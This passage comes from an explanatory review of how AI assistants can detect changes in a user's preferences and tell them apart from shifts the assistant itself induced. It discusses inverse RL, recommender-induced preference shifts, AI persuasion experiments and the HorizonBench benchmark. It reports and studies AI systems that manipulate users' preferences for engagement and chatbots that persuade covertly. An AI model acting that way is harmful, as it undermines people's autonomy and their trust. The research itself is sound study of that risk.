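2. Raise the probability of the reward functions whose learners predicted those actions well.
3. Let every simulated learner experience what the person experienced, valued by its own reward function, and update its expectations.

Learning can make preferences easier to infer. In the paper's simplest example, a person chooses between two actions, each of which can yield an apple or a banana. If both fruits are equally likely whichever action she takes, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing. A learner who doesn't know the odds, gets an apple and then repeats the action has revealed that she likes apples. In a larger simulated grid, learners' choices revealed more about their preferences than experts' choices did when choices were noisy, and less when choices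 were precise.

The algorithm doesn't need an exact theory of how the person learns. One setting in the model determines how much a learner relies on the final outcome of each attempt rather than on step-by-step estimates. When the true value of this setting was 0.5, an algorithm that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20%, five times that of a random guess. The algorithm did about as poorly as one with no model of learning only when the assumed value was far off.

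The opposite mistake was just as bad, because the algorithm also did barely better than guessing when it treated an expert as a learner. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume by default that its principal is learning. Each new experience moves the simulated learners' estimate by 1/(n + 1) of the remaining gap, where n is the number of earlier experiences. By that rule, the sixth lentil stew moves the principal's opinion of lentils by a sixth of the gap, while her 301st steak barely changes her opinion of steak. Learning by tasting is thus a plausible explanation for a change in her opinion of a new dish but a poor one for a dish she has eaten for years, although news about the farm could change her mind about either.

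### Evolving decisions about liver transplants

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, apply a similar idea to real decisions. They model a decision-maker who doesn't know which features of a situation matter, acts on her current beliefs and revises them after seeing results. An observer sees the situations and her choices, but not her beliefs or the value she gets from the results. One version of the method assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that her beliefs tend to change smoothly.

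They applied the second version to 2,500 American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. For each donated organ, the data covered the recipient and two other patients who were waiting. The method estimated how much weight the decisions gave to eight features at each point in time. In 2000, creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and INR, a measure of blood clotting, were among the least important. Their weight rose after 2002, when a severity score based largely on them came into use. It fell later in the decade, as more patients received exceptions from the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method had no information about any of these events.

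This is good evidence that the method can trace a change in behavior, but the cause of the change is less clear. Doctors may have learned that the two measures predict survival, started following a new rule, or come to value different outcomes. The weights would look much the same in each case. Hüyük and colleagues write that the method doesn't identify anyone's real intentions, and they warn against running it first and then looking for events that fit the curve. An assistant should likewise list possible causes and their dates before it looks at when the principal's choices changed.

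In simulations with 500 decisions, they compared the smooth version with two alternatives. The table shows the average error in the estimated beliefs:

| Simulated decision-maker | One fixed reward | Record split into five parts at detected changes | Smoothly changing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything from the start | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.201 |
| Learns from results | 0.206 | 0.334 | 0.178 |
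| Learns everything at once, halfway through | 0.262 | 0.294 | 0.150 |
| Learns at a steady pace | 0.165 | 0.282 | 0.134 |

Splitting the record did worse than assuming that nothing changed, probably because each part had too little data. In another simulation, with 2,500 decisions and two large, abrupt changes, splitting did about as well as the smooth version (0.310 against 0.308), and a fixed reward did far worse (1.158). With one principal's data, sharing evidence across time seems safer than estimating preferences anew after every suspected change.

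Later methods are faster or more general but make strong assumptions about learning. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies decision-makers who update their behavior in batches, as many recommendation systems do. Records of their behavior contain contradictions because they act differently in the same situation as they gain experience. A monitor like WATCH would report this as a concept shift, but *IBCB* uses it to infer a single underlying reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) groups successive attempts and treats behavior within each group as if it were constant. Choosing the group size involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a sliding window. The first method requires knowing which bandit algorithm the learner uses, and the second requires knowing its learning rate, but neither is known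 for a person making everyday choices such as what to eat for dinner.

### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) would explain every apparent change of taste by changed circumstances. They hold that tastes are stable and much the same for everyone, and their explanations often rely on shadow prices rather than market prices.

Their model treats a household as a small factory. People don't value a concert ticket for itself but use it, together with time and skill, to produce something they do value, such as the appreciation of music. What one unit of appreciation costs them in time and money is its shadow price. In simplified form:

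- Utility depends on music appreciation and everything else, and this function never changes.
- Music appreciation depends on listening time and on musical skill.
- Musical skill grows with past music appreciation.

Someone who listens to a lot of music builds up skill at appreciating it, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. In their account, she gets more out of each hour, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and she consumes more of it, even though her preferences haven't changed. Marshall, an earlier economist, had described the same person as acquiring a taste for good music.

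With heroin the process runs in reverse. Past use reduces the ability to feel euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If the user's demand for euphoria barely falls as it becomes more expensive, she takes more and more heroin while feeling less and less euphoria, even though her tastes haven't changed.

A principal could switch from meat to lentils in the same way. Suppose her first lentil stew took an hour to make and her twentieth takes 25 minutes. If she has always valued a good dinner and a free evening, she now has more reason to make the stew, even though its ingredients cost the same.

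Stigler and Becker defend the approach by its results. They argue that economists stop looking for an explanation once they attribute a change to tastes, and that those who rule this out keep looking and often find one. They concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof".

A short construction makes Strohmaier and Messerli's objection to such models precise. Suppose a person's utility function really does change, and call it u_t(x) at time t. One can define a new function U(x, k), where k stands for her accumulated experience, and choose k_t so that

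U(x, k_t) = u_t(x)

at every time. U never changes and fits her behavior perfectly. Unless something other than her choices limits k, the claim that tastes are stable rules out nothing she could do.

This objection refutes the general thesis as a claim about the world, but not every explanation of this type. For instance, the assistant can partly measure cooking skill, and an explanation based on it leads to a further prediction. If the principal eats less meat only because lentils have become easier to cook, she should still order steak in restaurants as often as before. An assistant can use Stigler and Becker's approach to generate such hypotheses, then drop those whose predictions fail.

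Philosophers have also questioned whether new information can explain every change of preference. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) compares a model in which only a person's information changes with one in which her prior beliefs may also change and one in which her fundamental desires may change as well. *A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List 2011) argues that explanations based only on information miss changes that come from experience or from psychological changes other than learning. In its model, each option has many features, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. If the principal begins to care about animal welfare, that feature starts to affect her choices of eggs and leather shoes as well as dinner, even if she has learned nothing new about farming.

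### Evidence for a real change

A real change of preference is more likely if the new behavior persists when the old circumstances return, or if it also appears in contexts that those circumstances don't affect.

If the lack of guests fully explained the drop in the principal's meat share, the share should return to 80% once her friends move back and she again has guests on 80% of evenings. If it stays at 50%, something else changed. When both explanations start out equally likely, about two weeks of dinners are enough on average to make the right one 20 times as likely as the other.

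But persistence rules out only the circumstances that have returned. The principal doesn't forget how to cook lentils when her friends move back, and she doesn't forget what she read about the farm. The second kind of evidence helps with these cases. Suppose her guests became rarer at about the same time as she practiced cooking lentils and read worrying reports about the farm and about her health. If just one of the following explains the whole fall, the assistant should expect:

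| Explanation | Dinners once guests return | Restaurant meals | Dinners with meat from another farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer guests | Old meat share returns | As before | Less meat |
| Better at cooking lentils | Less meat | As before | Less meat |
| Distrusts the farm | Less meat | As before | Old meat share returns |
| Believes that meat is unhealthy | Less meat | Less meat | Less meat |
| Lost her taste for meat | Less meat | Less meat | Less meat |

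This works only if the contexts are unrelated. Lunch at home is weak evidence about dinner at home because the same groceries, cooking skills and prices affect both. A restaurant meal on a business trip is better evidence, since few of the alternative explanations apply there.

The last two rows are identical because a belief about all meat affects the principal's choices wherever she eats. Other choices may still separate them. If she also cuts down on butter and salty snacks, a concern about health explains more of her behavior than a loss of appetite for meat does. A later all-clear from her doctor would be even more informative. If she then goes back to steak, she probably never lost her taste for it. If she doesn't, the doctor's earlier advice no longer explains her choices, but the assistant can't tell whether she had lost her taste for meat by the time her choices first changed or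 lost it during the months without it.

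## Separating a change of preference from the agent's own influence

The assistant's menus are part of the principal's circumstances, and the assistant chooses them in response to her earlier behavior. The menus may therefore have caused the fall in her meat share.

The order, defaults and framing of a menu can change what the principal picks without changing her preferences. In that case, her old choices return when the old menu is restored. Repeated exposure and persuasion can change the preferences themselves, so that she picks lentils, for example, wherever they appear on the menu. This is an induced shift, meaning that the agent's own actions caused it, whereas a natural shift would have happened without them.

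Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model what an AI does separately from how the interface presents it, because the AI's policy determines its actions, while designers and institutions often determine the presentation. If an assistant logs its recommendations but not the order an app designer put them in, the log omits something that may have changed the principal's choices. The wording of a question can also affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two numbers carry the same information. Making a choice can change how she later rates the options.

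### Why ordinary records can't separate the causes

Suppose the vegetarian dish has stood first every evening since March 2. Leaving aside chance and outside events,

fall in meat share = effect of the new order + effect of changed preferences

The record gives only the total, 30 points. The order may account for all of it or none of it, and observing more evenings with the same menu would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is due to the order. Natural and induced shifts are hard to separate for the same reason, since the record shows how her tastes developed with this assistant but includes no evenings without it.

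Comparing the evenings before and after March 2 can't rule out the effects of other events around that time, and the comparison is even less useful if the assistant adapts to her choices. The assistant then offers lentils more often because she picked them, which may lead her to pick them more often. The record shows more lentils in both the menus and her choices, whichever of the two changed first.

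Neither low dynamic regret nor a rising share of accepted suggestions can show whether a principal's preferences changed independently or because of the agent's influence. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that an AI alignment standard that counts only satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

### Randomizing the order of the menu

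The assistant can find out how the order of the dishes affects her choice by flipping a coin every evening to decide which comes first. Suppose that after 120 evenings, 60 with each order, she has picked meat on 75% of evenings when it was listed first and on 50% when it was listed second. The order therefore explains 25 of the 30 points. The coin makes guests, hot weather and news about the farm equally likely under both orders, so they can't easily produce this difference and the assistant doesn't need to record them.

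The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.75 × 0.25/60 + 0.5 × 0.5/60) = 0.085

The difference of 25 points is about 2.9 standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The remaining 5 points could be a small loss of taste for meat or no change at all. She used to pick meat on 80% of the evenings when it was listed first and now picks it on 75%, but the standard error of the new figure alone is 5.6 points. Even if the assistant knew the old share exactly, it would need about 590 evenings with meat listed first to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point change. That would take more than three years of choosing the order by coin flip.

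The test also corrects the old estimate. Suppose that, in the logistic choice model, coming first adds a fixed amount to a dish's appeal. The meat shares of 75% when meat comes first and 50% when it comes second then imply an advantage of 0.55 for whichever dish is first and a preference for meat of 0.55, which would give a meat share of 63% on a menu without any order. If coming first added as much in the past, the old 80% corresponds to only 70% on such a menu, so the assistant had overestimated her liking for meat all along.

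An assistant that infers preferences from choices between two products should look at each presentation order separately, because the average can mislead. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, notes that an agent that always picks the first product chooses each product exactly half the time when the order is balanced, which looks like indifference. Across 14,976 trials, the agents in the study picked the first option 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the products gave them little other basis for choosing. If the principal lets such an agent buy her groceries, an assistant that learns from the purchases may mistake the effect of a web page's layout for her taste.

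The effect of position on people can be much smaller than in the dinner example. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which frequent e-book readers chose a book from a large catalog. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants picked one, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. When a conventional search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. The difference between the two interfaces wasn't statistically significant.

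### The slow influence that this test misses

The coin flip lets the assistant compare the same person, with the same history, under two orders. If two months of lentils have given her a taste for them, she brings that taste to every evening, whichever dish comes first. Suppose her preference for meat drops by another 0.55. Her meat share falls from 75% to 63% when meat is first and from 50% to 37% when it is second. The difference between the orders is now 27 points instead of 25, so the measured order effect barely changes. The assistant can see that both shares fell, but it can't tell from the coin flips whether its own menus are the reason.

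To measure slow influence, the agent has to randomize the exposure itself. Alternating months with many lentils and months with none is a weak design because a year has only twelve months, and a taste the principal acquires in March persists into April.

Randomizing across dishes works better. The assistant could take 20 dishes she has never tried, pick ten at random to offer regularly for three months, and hold back the rest. It would then offer her one dish from each group, in random order, on each of 60 evenings. If exposure has no effect, she should pick the familiar dish about half the time. A share of 65% would be 2.3 standard errors above that. This calculation understates the uncertainty, because she may have liked the ten chosen dishes better anyway, and coming to like a lentil stew may also make her like a lentil soup that the assistant held back. Even a clear result wouldn't show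 whether she acquired a taste for the dishes or learned that they were good.

A company with many users can more easily separate the agent's influence from other causes of preference change by randomly assigning different agent policies to different people. This shows a policy's average influence, but not whether a particular principal's preferences would have changed without it.

### Predicting preferences under another policy

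Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to answer that question with a model. They study recommender systems, which repeatedly show users a selection of items and observe what they pick. Their method predicts how preferences would develop under a policy that nobody has deployed yet:

1. Train a neural network on past selections and choices. From a user's history, it estimates how likely each possible set of current preferences is. A logistic choice model turns these estimates into a prediction of the next choice, and training makes the predictions match what users actually picked.
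2. Let the new policy make a selection for a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs show where preferences would probably go.
3. Do the same with a baseline policy and compare.
4. If the new policy is to be trained further, reward it less for value that exists only because of the shift it caused.

For the comparison in step 3, they take the items a user picks under the new policy and value them twice:

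distance = sum over all steps of (value under the preferences the policy induces − value under the baseline preferences)

Suppose the principal picks lentils on 20 evenings in a month. If each lentil dinner is worth 1 to her now but would have been worth 0.2 had the assistant followed the baseline policy, the distance is 20 × (1 − 0.2) = 16. The distance would be zero if she would have liked lentils just as much under the baseline.

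"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" uses two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which the paper calls a very crude baseline because it treats every change as suspicious. The other is what the paper calls natural preferences, those the user would have developed with a recommender that selects items at random. In the penalized version of training, the policy earns the sum of each chosen item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

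The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they knew. These users gradually adopted preferences that were convenient given what they expected the system to show them. In some regions of preference space they also chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there. The table shows the total value of the items they picked over ten steps:

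| Recommender | Under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up enjoying items that they would earlier have found worthless and that they wouldn't have come to like if the items they saw had been chosen at random. The penalty removed most of this gap and reduced engagement by about 30%.

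Those figures were calculated with full access to the users' true preferences. A real operator would have to rely on the learned model, which gave more mixed results. It still ranked the penalized recommender as safer, so an operator could use it to identify which policy influenced users more. But in the worst case, the long-term recommender, it missed more than half of the influence. The true distance from natural preferences was 7.49 + 1.09, or about 8.6, while the learned model's figures imply only 3.5.

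The method also needs data from many different policies, since a model trained on only one kind of menu must extrapolate to predict how people respond to others. A single assistant can't get such data from its own principal's record and would have to use other people's. The method also requires specifying the choice model in advance. In the simulation, predictions stayed fairly accurate when the choice model was somewhat wrong, and poor predictions of choices were a warning sign that it was wrong. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they expect real preferences to depend on many beliefs that their simulated users didn't have.

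### Natural compared with what?

Random recommendations are an odd stand-in for life without the assistant, because they can change preferences too. Someone who gets random dishes for a year will try things she would never have ordered and may come to like some of them. In the simulation, preferences under the random recommender drifted toward the region opposite the one that the engagement-seeking recommenders favored. Carroll and colleagues can't measure what a user would look at if she knew all the available content and decided for herself, so they chose the random recommender as an approximation.

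Whether the assistant caused a shift can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose the principal's meat share is now 50%. It would have been 60% with random menus, stayed at 80% without any assistant, and fallen to 40% with a human dietitian. The assistant has then lowered her meat share by 10 points relative to random menus, lowered it by 30 relative to no assistant, or raised it by 10 relative to the dietitian.

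*Constructive Alignment* argues that the right baseline depends on the setting. In education, it may be the influence of a human tutor rather than no tutor. The paper proposes limiting the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, both at any single moment and in total over time. If preferences can't be observed, an observer can instead compare choices in a fixed situation, such as a test menu that stays the same all year. The paper also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. If the system caused a large shift away from heroin, it would break both limits, but few people would object.

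Detecting a shift in preferences can't settle which baseline to use when estimating how much of the shift the assistant caused. The estimate is meaningful only relative to that baseline, and the choice of baseline is the most debatable part of the answer, so an assistant that reports the estimate should also report the baseline.

### Why optimization can reward an induced shift

An agent can shift a person's preferences by accident, through menu design, or because its training rewards the shift. Carroll and colleagues explain how training can do this using dynamic-reward Markov decision processes, in the 2024 paper that describes Alice and her soothing health assistant. An ordinary Markov decision process has states and actions, as in IRL, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates outcomes.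 Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move her from one to another. A policy influences her if it makes some sequence of reward functions more or less likely than it would be under an inaction policy, in which the agent does nothing.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and every later exposure gives +100. An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

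An assistant can have an incentive to change the principal's tastes even if it has no intention to manipulate her. Suppose it earns a point for every dinner she accepts. She accepts 80% of its meat dinners, but would accept 90% of its lentil dinners if she came to love lentils. Changing her taste would lead to 20 additional refusals, which the higher acceptance rate would offset after 200 evenings. An agent that plans for two years will therefore change her taste. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best achievable without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

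Making an agent plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing the user. Clickbait gets more clicks today but reduces the user's trust later, so only an agent that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

When a principal's preferences shift toward ones the assistant can satisfy more easily, there is extra reason to suspect the assistant's influence. The shift doesn't prove influence, because people also get used to whatever is available. The usual warning signs will be missing, since acceptance and satisfaction go up.

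The paper compares eight objectives that such an agent could pursue, and each has a serious flaw:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her old preferences |
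| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had under inaction | Can still reward influence, and rules out improving on the natural path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers right now, ignoring the future | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | A single one chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and influence may still pay |
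| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD requires a policy to score at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that qualify, it picks one that no other policy can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always qualifies, so the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations, and ParetoUD's inventors say much the same.

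Better detection would help with only some of these flaws. The natural shifts and constrained objectives can't be used without an estimate of how preferences would have developed if the assistant had done nothing, and the assistant lacks that estimate. But the objectives fail even in the examples, which assume that the agent knows every reward function and exactly how each one changes. The formal model also doesn't determine which influence is bad. If the story were changed and the numbers kept the same, Bob's conversion could look like a good education.

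### Measured influence on people

How strongly the assistant should suspect that it caused a change in preference depends partly on how much AI systems influence people in practice. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found large immediate effects on people's choices, but the lasting effects were much smaller.

In the book experiment, active persuasion influenced choices far more than position did. When the chatbot tried to talk participants into sponsored books, 61.2% picked one. With a visible "Sponsored" label and a warning, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% picked one. Only 22% of participants who faced open persuasion without a label noticed any steering, as did 15% of those who faced hidden persuasion. A principal's statement that her assistant hasn't influenced her is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

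Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar for their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had been talked into a book valued it about as much as others valued theirs. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Telling a principal how the assistant steered her and offering the choice again might therefore expose some choices that depended on the steering, although some people may reverse a choice only because they resent the manipulation. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's taste in books changed.

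Persuasion on political issues fades substantially. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a given position, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, but only 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, a conversation with an AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, but had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

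Smaller or less complete studies suggest that some effects persist. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested about 50 people, each with a persuasive and a neutral chatbot. Their moral judgments moved toward the persuasive chatbot's position, and the difference from the neutral chatbot remained after two weeks, though it was only just statistically significant with two outliers removed. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to different AI conversations about sustainability or to none. Talking to an animated character led to more sustainable product choices right afterward than text chat or no conversation did. At the follow-up, people who had talked to a beluga whale character differed most clearly from the control group, but direct tests didn't establish that the whale worked better than every other character.

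A personal assistant differs from all of these chatbots because people use it every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested repeated exposure with 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. By the end, desire for future AI companionship was 5.8 points out of 100 higher among people with the relationship-seeking versions than among people with the relationship-avoiding versions. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation each, and a month later the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A short test of a personal assistant could therefore miss an influence that builds up over weeks.

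In the same trial, users found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, they reported increasing sadness when conversations ended. An assistant that tracked ratings would conclude that its principal was losing interest, while one that tracked attachment would conclude the opposite. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health, and giving the model a memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference.

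Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured a preference more directly. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after, they said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Change for choosing a human |
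|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |

Because topics were assigned randomly, the non-personal group is a baseline that also had daily contact with the AI. Personal conversations raised the preference for AI by 12.8 points more than non-personal ones did. However, the groups already differed by 11 points at the start, more than random assignment usually produces with several hundred people in each. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The analysis adjusts for initial preferences, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

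It is also unclear what changed in these people. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of participants who had just talked to an AI about an emotional experience chose to talk to an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. Talking to the AI also raised participants' opinion of how supportive an AI can be. They may have wanted good support all along and learned that an AI could provide it. In that case, the AI changed a belief and a derived preference for talking to an AI, but not the basic preference for good support.

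An average is weak evidence about a single principal. A difference of 12.8 points could mean that about one person in eight changed sides and nobody else's preference changed. Neither month-long trial measured preferences again after the daily conversations stopped, so neither shows whether the change would last without them, as it must to count as a preference shift.

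## How well language-model assistants notice changed preferences

So far, the assistant's record has consisted mostly of choices it can count. An assistant built on a language model has months of conversation instead. Some preferences come up only once or twice, so evidence about them can't build up evening by evening as it does in a CUSUM, but a single remark can reveal more than a month of dinner choices. Suppose the principal says in March that she loves a good steak and mentions in June that her cardiologist was worried by her test results. She never says she wants to eat less meat, but most friends would still hesitate to take her to a steakhouse.

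The assistant has to draw the same conclusion, but its memory can make this harder. A typical memory system stores past remarks and retrieves those most similar to the current request. When the principal asks for dinner ideas, the system retrieves the remark about steak but not the one about the cardiologist.

### How HorizonBench works

Real conversations don't reveal what someone prefers at a given moment, so researchers can't use them alone to mark an assistant's answers right or wrong. Li and colleagues got around this by working backward. In their benchmark, HorizonBench, a program decides what a simulated user prefers and when this changes, and language models write conversations to match:

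1. Give the user a profile and a set of linked preferences, so that a new diet can also affect which restaurants she likes.
2. At each possible life event, change two to five linked preferences with a probability of 15%, a rate based on their survey of real people.
3. Write a short conversation in which the user mentions the event but not the new preferences.
4. Write later conversations that fit the new preferences, which may or may not come up.
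5. At least 30 days after a preference last came up, have the user ask for something that depends on it, and offer five replies. One fits her current preference and the others fit different ones. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one.

After a breakup in September, one simulated user likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and imagery. By November, after several major events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a boost of confidence. The assistant should give her three steps, because a story would follow her outdated preference.

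The benchmark doesn't distinguish basic from derived preferences. If the principal gives up steak only because she has come to believe it is bad for her heart, that still counts as a change, because a different reply now suits her.

There are 360 simulated users and 4,245 questions, 59% of which are about changed preferences. Each history covers six months and averages about 4,300 messages, roughly as much text as a 400-page book.

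Li and colleagues began with 45,006 candidate questions. They showed each one to five language models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. This removes questions that a model can answer from the wording of the replies, but it also distorts the scores. A model that picks the most natural-sounding reply without using the history will often choose the same wrong answers as those five models, so it can score below the 20% expected from picking at random.

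### What 25 models got wrong

Ten of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested on all the questions scored below 20%, including OpenAI's GPT-5 with 13.5%. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. In a version that kept every question missed by at least three of the five filter models, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The raw scores therefore depend heavily on how the questions were filtered and don't show how often an assistant would make mistakes in ordinary use.

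All 25 models tested on the benchmark did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). When they got a question about a changed preference wrong, they picked the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they chose evenly among the four wrong replies.

Both effects are small. On HorizonBench, the average model gives about 22 outdated answers per 100 questions about changed preferences, compared with 19 if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. It also gets about 72 of 100 questions wrong when the preference hasn't changed. Most errors on the benchmark are therefore not failures to notice a change.

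The 29.2% also depends on which model wrote the conversations. When OpenAI's o3 wrote them, the tested models picked the old preference in 38.2% of their wrong answers. The figures were 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which together supply three-quarters of the questions. Both are close to the 25% expected by chance. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three writing models. The 25% baseline is also rough, because a model that never saw the history might still pick the old preference more or less often than the other wrong replies, depending on how natural each reply sounds.

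Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it widened to 5.7 points when the histories were shorter and the preference had come up within the previous two weeks. The gap was larger when users only hinted at their preferences (3.6 points) than when they stated them outright (1.8 points).

### Finding the relevant remark and drawing the conclusion

A model may fail because it can't find the relevant conversations in a long history, or because it finds them and doesn't draw the right conclusion. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took 200 questions and cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or expressed the new preference. This left about 5,300 tokens, or word pieces, instead of 117,000. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user says what her preference now is. They tested two newer models, OpenAI's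 GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so finding the relevant ones was not the main obstacle. Stating the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer the change even when given all the evidence.

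This conclusion is well supported for GPT-6 Astra. Adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox in the same place barely changed its score, while a paraphrase that conveyed the change without naming the new preference raised it by 16.9 points. For Gemini 4 Argon, the irrelevant sentence raised the score by 4.6 points and the paraphrase by 6.7, so part of its 11-point gain may be unrelated to the sentence's content.

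A person taking the test would also show some of this gain. Li and colleagues gave human annotators the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, and asked which of five preferences the user now had. The majority of three annotators chose the intended one for 86.7% of 60 questions. In another check, the two newer models read single replies and identified the intended preference in about 82% of cases. If errors on the two tasks are independent, someone who matched the annotators at inferring changes and the models at recognizing the right reply would score about 71% without the added sentence and 82% with it, also a gain of 11 points. Gemini 4 Argon may therefore infer changes about as well as people do, although the annotators had an easier task because they knew which preference to consider.

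When newer models answer wrongly, they give the outdated preference more often than older models did. With the full history, the old preference made up 41% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's. The small average for the 25 older models may therefore understate the share of current models' errors that comes from outdated preferences. However, 200 questions are a small sample, and Li and colleagues selected them differently from the full set.

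A later conversation that shows the new preference in use helps an assistant notice the change. Without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on questions with such a conversation and 20.2% on questions where the event was the only evidence. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.9% and 51.4%, respectively. An assistant that misses what the cardiologist's warning implies may still notice the change when the principal later asks for a lentil recipe.

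### Why retrieval misses the event

Rereading six months of conversation for every request is slow and expensive, so many assistants use retrieval, which selects a few past messages and gives the model only those. Some methods look for shared words and others compare numerical representations of meaning, but both rank messages by similarity to the request. A message about a diagnosis or a new job isn't similar to a question about dinner, so retrieval can miss it even when it should change the answer.

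HorizonBench records which conversation contains each event, so Li and colleagues could check how often retrieval found the event. BM25, a standard word-matching method, found it for 18.5% of the questions, while the same number of messages drawn at random would have included it for 22.1%.

Every retrieval method tested lowered accuracy for every model. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40% and 43% with retrieval. The share of wrong answers that gave the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%. Retrieval misses the event and also removes surrounding conversation that might have cast doubt on the old statement.

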